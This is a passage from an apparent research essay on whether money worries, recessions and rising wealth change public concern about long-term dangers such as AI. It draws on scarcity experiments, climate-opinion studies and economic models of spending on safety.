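In 2012 Mullainathan, Shafir and the psychologist Anuj Shah published five experiments that became the main evidence for tunnelling. They made people "poor" or "rich" by randomly giving them small or large budgets in a game. In one game, 68 people fired blueberries at targets with a slingshot. Poor players had three shots per level and rich players had 15. Among players who could not borrow, the poor aimed for longer and earned 2.31 points per shot, against 1.67 for the rich. Other players could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest. In this group, the poor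 borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich borrowed 2%, and borrowing lowered the poor players' scores. The researchers concluded that scarcity had focused the poor on the current level and made them neglect how many later shots they would lose by borrowing.

Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated all five experiments, with between 876 and 1,439 usable participants in each. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), they report that nine of their 13 original analyses gave the same result, two gave a much weaker one and two failed to replicate. Poor players again aimed for longer and borrowed more. One of the original experiments had suggested that scarcity tires the mind, but this time poor players did slightly better than rich ones on the test that followed the game.

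The evidence for neglect weakened the most. In 2012, poor players who spent longer aiming also borrowed more, as if concentrating on the present had made them overlook the consequences of borrowing, but this link disappeared in the larger sample. In another of the original games, a preview of the next question had helped only the rich players, supposedly because the poor ones were too absorbed to use it. When the game was rerun, the preview made no significant difference to either group. Shah and colleagues accept that neglect needs more testing, though they consider focus and over-borrowing well established.

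In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) argue that even the results that held up may have little to do with attention. They compared the first three shots of each level, which both rich and poor players could take, and found no meaningful difference in points. The rich had a lower average because they kept shooting when few targets were left. The poor borrowed more because they had more chances to. They ran out of shots and could borrow on 45% of levels, compared with only 2% for the rich. When they had the chance, the rich always borrowed, while the poor did so 69% of the time.

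The three researchers then ran a version of the game in which both groups could give up shots now to insure against a "drought" that might destroy points later. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to asking people to make a sacrifice to guard against a future disaster. The poor bought nearly as many of the eight worthwhile policies as the rich did, an average of 4.7 compared with 4.9, though they should have bought clearly fewer if scarcity made people neglect the future. They were also less likely than the rich to buy two policies that weren't worth the shots.

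tho Pesch and colleagues also discuss an eye-tracking study in which people ordered from a menu. Those with a small budget spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount, which sounds like tunnelling, but they were just as likely to ask for the discount. And people seem more likely to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla appearing in a video, just before payday, when money is tightest. That finding is only a correlation, but it points away from a narrow tunnel. Nor have supporters of the theory agreed on what lies outside the tunnel, so they can put any good decision by a poor person down to focus and any bad one down to neglect.

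### Whether money worries use up mental capacity

A broader version of the theory holds that money worries take up mental capacity that people need for everything else. Even without tunnelling, this would make it harder for people to think about a subject as complicated as unfriendly AI.

In 2013 Anandi Mani and three colleagues, including Mullainathan and Shafir, reported tests on 464 sugarcane farmers in India. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 pattern puzzles before the harvest, when they were short of money, and 5.45 after it, when they were better off. They were not eating less before the harvest, so hunger is an unlikely explanation. The same team asked shoppers in New Jersey how they would deal with imaginary financial problems. Expensive problems lowered the test scores of people on lower incomes but not those of the better off.

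The experiments with shoppers were soon criticized. *Scarcity*, a chapter of online notes on decision-making, reports that Wicherts and Scholten found the effect only when they divided people into rich and poor, not when they used actual incomes. Mani's team found the effect again by pooling three experiments. This objection does not apply to the study of farmers, because the researchers compared the same people at two points in the year.

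Carvalho and colleagues made a similar comparison in a rich country, randomly assigning 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take a survey shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in the bank, but they did no worse on tests of memory, concentration and reasoning, and their decisions were no less consistent. This was also true of those under the most financial strain. The shortage was brief, though, and everyone knew when it would end, so lasting poverty could still have an effect. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues still argue that mental load rises as payday approaches.

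Other studies tested whether reminders of money are enough to distract poorer people. Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance*, had 4,280 Hungarians write down what came to mind when they saw phrases such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex", or neutral ones, and then tested their attention. The phrases about money affected poorer and richer people similarly. They made people think about scarcity but not worry about their finances, so real worry might still harm attention. An earlier review of 13 such studies had found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely. The typical study had only 96 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

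Some findings from outside the laboratory support the theory. Szecsi and colleagues cite research in which pupils from poorer neighbourhoods did worse on school exams that had more questions about money. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (2026) describes a study of Brazilian farmers in which losses of income predicted poorer attention and impulse control. Serious hardship may well impair thinking in some circumstances, but the payday and Hungarian results cast doubt on whether ordinary money worries reliably do so.

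### Whether people short of money care less about the future

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 published studies of scarcity online to test how much of the wider literature would hold up, using samples 2.5 times the size of the originals. Only four of the replications reported in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (2021) produced a significant result. Shah and three co-authors found mistakes in the analysis, which the auditors fixed in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022). The auditors also withdrew and redid one replication after a complaint from other researchers, and acknowledged that only 18 of the 20 original effects had been significant. These changes did not affect the four significant results. Shah and his co-authors later published a reply, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

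Most of the successes involved people who thought about being short of money and then made financial decisions. In one, a study of discounting, imagining a loss of income made people favour immediate rewards. So there is fairly good evidence that people who feel poor want money sooner. It is harder to establish whether they also care less about the future, because either motive would lead to the same choices.

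Carvalho and colleagues tested whether being short of money makes people more impatient in general or only makes them want cash sooner. About a thousand of their participants divided $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. When the earlier payment moved from four weeks away to the same day, people surveyed before payday shifted $10.60 more towards it than people surveyed afterwards. But the two groups chose alike between a shorter survey soon and a longer one a month later. General impatience should have affected both choices. The difference in the money task also seemed to come from people without credit cards, who could not easily borrow until payday.

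The researchers could also rule out that the annual discount rate was more than 1.05 percentage points higher before payday. An increase of that size would lower the weight of the harm 30 years away from 68 to 51, which is a real reduction but not enough to turn a serious worry into indifference.

A sudden crisis might have a stronger effect than a routine wait for wages. In late March 2020, as markets fell and unemployment rose, Blain and colleagues surveyed 1,145 Americans. Those who reported a larger effect of COVID-19 on their income discounted the future more steeply, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and usual income. Among 184 people surveyed again in June, those whose losses had grown also discounted more steeply than before. The effects were small to moderate. People who felt more fear, sadness and anger in March also discounted more steeply, as Haushofer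 and Fehr would expect. But all the choices were about money, so a shortage of cash could again explain much of the result.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. They first offered each person a hypothetical choice between about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and that amount plus 10% in a year. They scored the answers to this and similar questions from 0, for the most patient, to 19. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. People discounted future money more in countries with greater inequality or very high inflation, and less if they had more savings and other assets, except among the very wealthiest. A person's income relative to the national median did not predict their score.

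When prices are rising fast, it makes sense to take money now because it will buy less in a year. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with severe hyperinflation discounted future gains very steeply, but not future payments they would have to make. This matters for unfriendly AI because a catastrophe would be a loss, and economic turmoil can make people impatient to receive money without making them careless about what they could lose.

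### Money trouble and worry about extinction

Only the first of the four steps has solid support, though the second has some. People attend to what they lack, but the improvement in performance that Shah and colleagues reported probably came from the game's rules. Nobody has shown convincingly that this attention makes people neglect other things. People facing scarcity do discount future money more steeply, but much of this seems to reflect a need for cash.

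Applying any of these findings to existential risk requires another extrapolation. The experiments measured shots at targets, puzzles, and payments due within weeks or months. A typical question in the 2020 survey was whether people would rather have $55 today or $75 in 61 days. The median participant's discount rate (k) was 0.0137 per day, which implies taking the $55. At that rate, a harm given a weight of 1,000 if it happened today would get a weight of about 7 if it were 30 years away. Few people who save for a pension or worry about their grandchildren's future can be discounting the future that steeply, so choices between small sums are weak evidence of how people weigh disasters decades ahead.

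Tunnelling is also a poor explanation for how much concern people report when asked about AI. Asking whether AI could threaten human survival already draws the respondent's attention to the subject, and poor players in the insurance game had no trouble considering a future danger once someone pointed it out. If scarcity matters, its effect should appear mainly in answers to open questions, where people have to think of AI themselves.

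Little direct evidence links income or financial strain to worry about extinction, from AI or any other cause. The YouGov figures on what could end humanity are among the few relevant data. Poorer Americans chose AI slightly less often than richer ones, but chance could explain the gap. Many polls group answers by other characteristics instead. CBS News (2026), for example, breaks down answers about AI by gender, age, ideology, party and race, and by education among white respondents.

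More evidence exists on general attitudes to AI, and it gives little sign that poorer people are too preoccupied to worry. In an older American survey, GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, people with family incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI more than those with incomes below $30,000. The difference was small, at 0.16 standard deviations after GovAI allowed for education, party and other characteristics. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found more apprehension among people with less formal education, who also tend to earn less. Quinnipiac University (2025) reported a "stark divide" by household income over whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. All of this may reflect fear for jobs rather than fear of extinction, but if poorer people were neglecting the issue, they would have shown less worry than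 richer people.

Scarcity also can't be the main reason so few Americans name AI, because the share is low even among people who are financially comfortable. In September 2026, 1% of Americans gave Gallup an answer about technology. Even if half the population felt no financial strain and everyone who gave such an answer belonged to that half, only 2% of that half would have named technology.

Defenders of the theory could reply that scarcity is a feeling, so well-paid people can also feel short of money or time. But if nearly everyone is preoccupied, it is hard to see why 30% of Americans in the same poll named the government or poor leadership, which has no more to do with paying the rent than AI does. And in May, richer and poorer Americans were almost equally likely to name an economic problem.

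A better test would ask the same people whether they think AI is likely to cause human extinction, which issues matter most to them, and whether they could raise $2,000 in an emergency, a measure of financial strain used by Carvalho's team. Asking again after some of them had lost a job would help separate the effects of hardship from those of education or politics. Studying a national recession cannot replace such a survey, because a recession changes the news and politicians' priorities as well as people's finances.

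## What recessions did to concern about climate change

Most research on how hard times affect public concern about long-term dangers is about climate change. Concern about it fell sharply in the United States and much of Europe around 2008–2011, during the Great Recession. Some researchers attribute the fall to unemployment, and others to politicians' growing division over climate policy in the same years. The dispute matters for unfriendly AI because most people see it and climate change as remote dangers and rank both below prices and jobs.

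### How far concern fell

In 2004, 26% of Americans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming. The share rose to 41% in 2007 and fell back to 28% by 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change* from The Journalist's Resource. The fall mostly reversed the earlier rise. Unemployment was much higher in 2010 than in 2004, yet about the same share of people worried a great deal, so unemployment alone cannot determine the level of concern.

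The Breakthrough Institute's *Partisans, the Weather, or the Economy?* compares several years of Pew Research Center polls on which issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. In 2007, 57% of Americans called jobs a top priority, and 57% said the same of the environment. By 2009, jobs had risen to 83% and the environment had fallen to 41%, with global warming at 30%. Respondents could name any number of top priorities, so choosing jobs did not require them to drop the environment. When unemployment had come down to 7.8%, the environment was back up to 52%, but global warming was at only 28%, last among 21 issues for the fourth year in a row.

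### The case that unemployment caused it

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), used Google searches as a measure of public interest. When a state's unemployment rate rose, people there searched less for "global warming". National survey data also showed that people in states with higher unemployment were less concerned about climate change, even after allowing for age, education and similar characteristics. In an earlier version, Kahn and Kotchen compared counties within California and found that a large rise in local unemployment could cut the priority people gave the environment by as much as half.

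All these estimates come from differences between places. This is useful because a president's speech reaches every state, so it cannot explain why concern fell more in some states than in others. But the comparison would mislead if the states that lost the most jobs also had politicians or newspapers that turned against climate policy. And searches measure people's attention, which can change while their worry stays the same.

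The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) studied changes in national opinion over time. As The Breakthrough Institute summarises their results, a rise of 2.1 points in American unemployment went with a fall of about 4 points in climate belief and concern, or 1.9 points for each point of unemployment. Unemployment rose from about 4.6% in 2007 to 9.3% in 2009, which implies a fall of roughly 9 points, most of what the polls found. Unusual weather explained some of the change in 2008 and 2009, but not why concern stayed low afterwards. The number of times *The New York Times* mentioned critics of climate science had no reliable effect.

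Because the United States had only one Great Recession, this method can't separate the recession's effect on concern from that of anything else that changed in 2008. Scruggs and Benegal therefore turned to Europe, where parties and the press were more united on the climate than in America. There, the share of people who called warming a serious issue fell by 2.5 percentage points for each additional point of national unemployment. The countries with the worst economies also tended to have the largest falls, a pattern that American party politics can hardly have caused.

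Kenny (2019), in *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*, compared 21 countries before and after the crisis. The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, had asked people to choose between protecting the environment, even at the cost of slower growth and some jobs, and putting growth and jobs first, even if the environment suffered somewhat. The average share choosing the environment fell only from 57% to 54%, but countries differed enormously:

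| Country | Chose the environment, 2004–2007 | Change by 2010–2014, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | −28 |
| United States | 54% | −16 |
| Sweden | 66% | 0 |
| Germany | 42% | +13 |
| Hong Kong | 40% | +21 |

Unemployment explained much of this variation. In Kenny's model, a typical person has a 62% chance of choosing the environment when unemployment is 3.5%, and a 45% chance when it is 12.5%. Economic growth and income per head made no clear difference once he took unemployment into account. The effect remained when he left out Spain, where unemployment rose sharply.

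Because the question mentions jobs, someone who cares as much about the environment as ever may still switch to choosing jobs when they are scarce, since giving them up would then do more harm. Kenny's result is therefore good evidence about how people make that trade-off, but weaker evidence about their concern for the environment.

Two later American studies link local unemployment to beliefs about climate change. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (Benegal, 2017) used surveys from 2006 to 2014 and found that economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans are changing the climate. *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?* (Meyer, 2022) followed the same individuals after the Great Recession. Among people in the labour force, a one-point rise in local unemployment lowered the chance of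 believing that climate change is real and requires action by three to five points. If the same effect applied to the full national rise in unemployment, belief in this group would have fallen by 14 to 24 points, more than the 13-point drop in Gallup's figure for worry among all adults. The effect may be real, but the estimate may be too large to apply to the country as a whole.

### The case that politicians caused it

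Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, studied what made American concern about climate change rise and fall from 2002 to 2010. They built a quarterly index of concern from 74 surveys by six polling organisations, which covered 84,086 people and used 14 different questions. Because percentages from differently worded questions are not directly comparable, they tracked how the answers to each question changed when a pollster repeated it, and combined those changes into the index.

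The index stood between 41 and 45 until 2005, according to an Ohio State University press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012). It rose to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007 and was below 45 by the end of 2008. Brulle and his colleagues compared these changes with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and signals from politicians and other leaders about how seriously to take an issue ("elite cues"). They measured elite cues by counting congressional statements, hearings and votes on the climate. They also accounted for unemployment, economic output, war deaths and the oil price.

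The strongest influences, in the order Columbia Journalism Review lists them, were Democrats' statements in favour of action, Republicans' votes against environmental bills, unemployment, economic output, and mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in *The New York Times*. News coverage also mattered, but it mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion.

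The timing partly supports the emphasis on politics. Concern rose in 2006 and 2007, when prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills. It rose again briefly in the second quarter of 2009, while the House of Representatives debated a major climate bill. Unemployment was still climbing then, so unemployment alone would not have predicted the rise. Concern fell back after the Senate refused to take up the issue.

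The study's abstract lists elite cues and economic conditions together as the largest influences on concern, though reports of the study often say that politics mattered more than economics. The model explains nearly 80% of the variation in concern, according to State of the Planet (2012), but the researchers tested at least nine possible influences on only nine years of quarterly data, or 36 quarters, so the good fit doesn't settle which influence matters more. Politicians also read polls, so some Republicans may have voted against climate bills because their voters had already lost interest.

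In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, the political scientist Michael Tesler (2017) isolated the effect of political cues by comparing doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, but politicians talk much more about the climate. If cues matter, conservatives who follow the news should be especially sceptical about the climate but not about evolution, and Tesler found that they were. He reached the same conclusion by comparing periods and countries and by running an experiment, which makes reverse causation a less likely explanation.

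Whether a political leader's message raises or lowers concern about climate change depends on who hears it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became more sceptical in reaction to messages from Democratic leaders. Brulle and colleagues found that Democrats' statements raised concern in the country as a whole. Both can be true if the same speech persuades Democrats and independents but makes Republicans more sceptical.

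The most direct challenge to the economic explanation is a study by Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017), who interviewed 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and again in 2011. They compared people whose finances or local job markets had worsened with people who had fared better. Neither kind of hardship clearly reduced belief in climate change or the priority people gave to climate policy. Opinions did shift with the environmental voting record of a person's representative in Congress, according to a summary by NCEL, an association of American state legislators.

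The study has two limits. First, it could not measure people's views before the crisis, because by October 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed and much of the fall in concern had already happened. Second, voting records changed partly because many districts elected new representatives in 2010. A district that was turning conservative might have elected a Republican and grown more sceptical about climate change without either causing the other.

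### Why national and individual data disagree

Studies of whole countries usually find that concern falls when unemployment rises, but studies that follow individuals often find little or no link. Kenny has published both kinds. In New Zealand between 2002 and 2008, neither changes in people's household finances nor changes in their view of the economy explained why their support for environmental protection fell. Jon Krosnick and Bo MacInnis also found that support for climate policies fell no more in the American states with the weakest economies than in other states.

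A calculation from Kenny's international results shows how both findings could be right. In his model, being unemployed lowers a person's chance of choosing the environment by about 3 percentage points. If unemployment rose by 9 points and only the newly unemployed changed their minds, national support would fall by less than a third of a point (9% of 3). But his model predicts a fall of 17 points for the same rise, so nearly all of the fall must come from people who still have jobs.

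Those people might fear for their own jobs, sympathise with neighbours who have lost theirs, or hear much more about the economy from newspapers and politicians. These influences affect rich and poor alike, so a study that compares people who did badly with people who did well would miss them. National figures include them, but cannot show which of the many things that happened in 2008 was responsible for a change in concern.

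The economy and elite cues are not fully separate explanations. A recession lets opponents of climate policy argue that the country cannot afford it, without disputing the science. If politicians vote against climate bills because of the recession and voters follow their lead, the recession has indirectly reduced public concern. A statistical model that holds politicians' behaviour constant would omit this indirect effect and understate the economy's importance.

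Hartmann and Preisendörfer (2023), in *The relationship between ecology and economy in German public opinion, 1984–2019*, used 35 years of data from the same German survey and found that the yearly national average of environmental concern mostly rose in good economic times and fell in bad ones. When they followed individuals, the results were less consistent and sometimes contradictory. The link also weakened over the decades. Lundquist, in *The economy-environment tradeoff* (2024), compared national conditions and individual priorities in dozens of countries and found that the link depends on people's politics, particularly in rich countries.

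The economy thus seems likely to affect people's priorities, though probably not mostly through personal hardship. This fits with there being only weak evidence that being short of money makes people neglect the future.

### Belief, worry, rank and willingness to pay

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. People can believe in climate change without worrying about it, or worry about it but rank it below other problems, as they can with AI. Some people who rank the climate highly would still not pay more for petrol.

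| What the survey measures | What happened in hard times | Strength of the link to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the problem is real | Fell in the United States | Disputed: Meyer finds a large effect, Mildenberger and Leiserowitz find none |
| Worry | Fell from 41% to 28% in Gallup's polls, 2007–2010 | Uncertain, because politics changed too |
| Rank against other issues | Environment fell from 57% to 41% in Pew's polls, 2007–2009 | Fairly strong across countries, weak among individuals |
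| Willingness to pay | Support for public spending on the environment fell in American recessions | Moderate, and weaker among people with higher incomes |

Climate change unsurprisingly falls in rank when more people are losing their jobs. Jobs are then a bigger problem, and a sensible person may rank them higher without changing any opinion about the climate. Kenny also describes an experiment in Britain in which he varied the order of the questions and found that thinking about the economy affected whether people wanted urgent action on climate change. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, though it concerns how much priority people give climate change rather than how much they worry about it.

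The fall in belief is harder to explain, as Scruggs pointed out in UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*. Losing a job gives people no new information about the climate. He and Benegal suggest that when a long-term worry competes with an immediate one, some people resolve the conflict by changing what they say about the facts. Doubting climate change is more comfortable than admitting that it is serious and that one would rather not pay to stop it. Pollsters also saw scepticism grow among Republicans in 2009 and 2010, as a law limiting carbon emissions became more likely. Some respondents who said that warming was not happening may have been expressing opposition to the law.

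The evidence on willingness to pay is the thinnest. Kenny cites American surveys from 1974 to 2012 in which recessions reduced support for environmental spending, but less among people with higher incomes. In a separate 2010 survey, income made no difference to people's willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. Support for spending, willingness to make a personal sacrifice, and choosing the environment over other people's jobs are three different attitudes.

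### Inflation, and climate concern since 2020

When the pandemic began, E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* asked whether climate skepticism would rise as it had in the Great Recession. Scruggs called the environment a "fair-weather friend". But Republican leaders were by then less united in rejecting climate science, and environmentalists had become better at playing down the cost of their policies. Unemployment soared, but worry about the climate barely changed. The shock was short and governments replaced much of the lost income, so this is only modest evidence against an economic effect on concern.

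The inflation of 2021–2023 was a different kind of economic stress. American prices rose faster than they had in forty years, but unemployment stayed below 4% for most of 2022 and 2023. If unemployment is what lowers the priority people give climate change, as Kenny's results suggest, that priority should have mostly held up. In January 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans considered climate change a top priority, which put it 17th of 21 issues. A decade earlier, when inflation was low and unemployment was nearly 8%, only 28% had said the same of global warming. The name of the issue had changed and Democrats had become much more concerned, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of inflation.

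In Europe the rise in prices was closely tied to energy. *What kind of energy transition* describes an experiment in seven European countries in December 2022, at the height of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. People judged policy packages that combined different approaches to growth, energy and help for households. The researchers expected investment in renewable energy to win more support if it came with compensation, especially among vulnerable people. Such an experiment can test whether the cost of a policy makes people less willing to support it, but not whether high prices made them worry less about the climate.

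The cost of living alone does not seem to explain the 1% that the environment and climate change drew in Gallup's open question in September 2026, because climate change ranked low in better times too. In June 2017, with unemployment a little above 4%, Americans put terrorism, health care, the economy and immigration ahead of the environment and energy, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019). The end of hard times evidently does not make a long-term danger a top priority.

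### What carries over to unfriendly AI

The climate studies suggest that a weak economy could lower AI's rank, but the effects they found are too small to explain why so few people name it. In one of the largest estimates, from California, high unemployment cut the environment's priority by as much as half. If economic stress had also halved the share of Americans who name technology as the most important problem, that share would be 2% without the stress instead of 1%.

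Unemployment might even increase concern about AI, the opposite of its effect on concern about climate change. People who lose jobs in a recession have little reason to blame climate change, and may see climate policy as a threat to the jobs that remain. But they may blame AI and want more limits on it. That would make AI a more prominent issue, though people would worry about work rather than human survival.

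Climate policy and AI regulation also differ in their costs to voters. Carbon taxes noticeably raise the price of fuel. Safety standards for AI companies would impose most of their direct costs on a few firms, so the conflict between safety and household budgets is less obvious. This could change if much of the country's investment or pension savings came to depend on AI. Opponents could then argue that the country cannot afford regulation, as opponents of climate policy did after 2008.

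The findings about elite cues probably apply best to AI, since most people have little first-hand knowledge of either danger and have to rely on others. YouGov's figures on what could end humanity showed a far smaller party gap for AI than for climate change, so opinion on AI could still become more partisan. Brulle's index fell more than eight points in little over a year as the American parties moved apart, and a similar split over AI regulation could reduce concern in one party just as fast. Some of that party's voters might then tell pollsters that they no longer believe in the danger, although the technology had not changed.

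## Why richer societies may spend more on safety

Recessions end within a few years, but decades of economic growth could have a more lasting effect on how much people care about remote dangers. Two theories predict such an effect. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up secure come to care about more than survival. Some economists argue that as people get richer, they value survival more relative to other things money can buy. Either theory could help explain why a society might neglect unfriendly AI at one level of income and spend a lot to prevent it at another.

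### Values formed in a secure childhood

Inglehart's 1971 theory combines two hypotheses. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) tests them against 35 years of surveys. The scarcity hypothesis is that people value most what they need most urgently. Those who lack food or physical safety put these first, while prosperous people give more weight to self-expression and the quality of life. The socialisation hypothesis is that adults largely keep the values that suited the conditions they grew up in. An economic boom therefore changes politics only after 15 or 20 years, when the children who grew up in it begin to vote.

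The standard survey measure asks people to pick the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart classifies people who pick the first two as materialists, people who pick the last two as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed.

In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. The young did not become more materialist as they aged. Recessions and inflation made every generation more materialist for a while, but each then returned to about where it had started. As the older generations died, postmaterialists came to outnumber materialists slightly in Western Europe and by two to one in the United States. In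 Pakistan, materialists still outnumbered postmaterialists by 55 to 1.

The shift has since slowed. By 2006, Western Europeans born after 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the previous two decades. Inglehart attributes this to rising inequality, unemployment and welfare cuts.

Some critics doubt that childhood conditions matter. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's answers later in life. Younger people scored higher because of their education, and the only economic conditions that mattered were those at the time of the survey. Some people may pick fighting rising prices, one of the four goals, just because prices are rising. In Dialogue Earth, researchers who had analysed 135 surveys from 80 countries doubted that renewed growth after a slump would revive postmaterialist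 priorities.

The theory makes no clear prediction about unfriendly AI. Secure people take physical survival for granted, so they might think less about extinction than others do. But Inglehart also found that people in countries that emphasise survival tend to want more development of technology and to expect scientific discoveries to help humanity. People in more secure countries are more sceptical on both points, so they may more readily believe that a new technology is dangerous.

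### Environmental concern in poor countries

Researchers have mostly tested the theory on concern about the environment, which should be weak in poor countries if Inglehart is right. Brechin and Kempton (1994) argued in *Global Environmentalism* that it was not, because grassroots environmental groups had multiplied in poor countries and international polls found plenty of concern there. In one of these polls, Gallup's Health of the Planet survey, people in poorer countries expressed more concern than people in richer ones on most questions. Three waves of the World Values Survey later showed no consistent link between a country's wealth and its people's concern.

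*Public Support for Environmental Protection* (Inglehart, 1995) used surveys from 43 countries to examine why people would make financial sacrifices for the environment. It distinguished "objective problems" from "subjective values". People in poor countries want to fix problems they can see, such as dirty water and polluted air, while people in rich countries hold values that lead them to care about the environment even when nothing nearby is obviously wrong.

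*International Public Opinion on the Environment* (1995), a review of two large surveys, partly supports this distinction. People in developing countries rated their local and national environments lower than people in industrial countries did. But both groups rated the global environment about the same, so local problems evidently did not keep people in poor countries from forming a view of the planet as a whole.

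In *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective*, by contrast, Franzen and Meyer used surveys from 1993 and 2000 and found more concern in richer countries, and among richer people within each country. Their measure combined beliefs and feelings about the environment with willingness to pay higher prices and taxes to protect it, and a rich person can agree to a higher tax with less hardship. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the survey questions. Wealth seems to affect how much people would pay more reliably than whether they worry.

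Unfriendly AI has done no visible local damage, so on Inglehart's account only values could make people care about it. But AI's present harms, such as job losses, are objective problems that people in rich or poor countries can complain about without holding postmaterialist values.

### The value of survival compared with consumption

The economic theory explains why richer societies may spend more on safety without assuming that their values change. Its premise is that each extra unit of consumption adds less to a person's life than the one before. A second car improves life less than the first did, for example, while an extra year of life gives a person more time to enjoy both cars.

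Let c be a person's yearly consumption and u(c) the utility, or wellbeing, that it brings, with death counted as zero. Let u′(c) be the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Suppose the person could lower this year's risk of death by a small amount Δ by giving up a share s of consumption. The sacrifice costs s × c × u′(c) in utility, and the gain is Δ × u(c). The two are equal when

s = Δ × u(c) / (c × u′(c))

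The fraction u(c) / (c × u′(c)) is the value of surviving the year, measured in years of consumption. If it is 4, the person would give up 0.4% of consumption to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

Whether this value rises with income depends on the form of u. Take u(c) = b − 1/c, where b is a constant that sets how good life can get. Then u′(c) = 1/c², and the value of survival is

(b − 1/c) / (1/c) = bc − 1

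If today's consumption is 1 and b is 5, the value is 1.5 at half of today's consumption, 4 at today's level and 9 at double. To cut the risk by the same tenth of a percentage point, the person would give up 0.15%, 0.4% or 0.9% of consumption. Someone at double today's level, with four times the income of someone at half, would thus pay six times as large a share, or 24 times as much money.

Economists usually write utility in a more general form, u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The example above has γ = 2, which means that doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an additional unit to a quarter. When γ is 1, the formula becomes logarithmic, u(c) = b + log c, and doubling consumption only halves that value. The table compares three cases, with the constants chosen so that survival is worth 4 at today's consumption in each.

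| Consumption | γ = 2 | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Today's | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Double | 9 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Ten times | 49 | 6.3 | 4 |

Under logarithmic utility, the value of survival still rises, but slowly. With γ = 0.75 it does not rise at all, and a rich society would spend the same share of its income on a given cut in risk as a poor one. The theory therefore depends heavily on γ, which economists have to estimate from people's behaviour.

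### Growth that first raises risk and later lowers it

In Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, the economist Charles Jones compared growth to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research raises consumption by a proportion g if it goes well, but with a small probability π it kills everyone. It is worth doing as long as

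g > π/(1 − π) × u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Suppose research would raise consumption by 2% and the risk of disaster is 0.1%. With γ = 2 and the constants used above, society should stop research once consumption reaches about four times today's level. Under logarithmic utility, it should stop only when consumption reaches several million times today's level, and with γ = 0.75 it should never stop.

This model leaves out research that makes people safer, so Jones built a second one in which scientists can work either on consumer goods or on saving lives. As people get richer, each life becomes more valuable, but as medicine and safety improve, there are fewer deaths left to prevent. If a 1% increase in life-saving goods lowers mortality by β%, the share of resources going to safety rises in the long run only when γ is greater than 1 + β. Consumption still grows in that case, but more slowly than it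 could. Across the range of values Jones considered plausible, its long-run growth averaged 56% of the feasible rate.

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to existential risk. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the risk of catastrophe in a given year is

yearly risk = d × A^α × x^β

A is the most people could consume with the technology they have, and it grows steadily. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The constant d sets the overall level of risk. A 1% advance in technology raises the risk by about α%, and a 1% cut in consumption lowers it by about β%.

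At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they would protect is worth less. They consume everything, and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they start giving up some consumption for safety. If γ is greater than 1, they give up enough to make the risk fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

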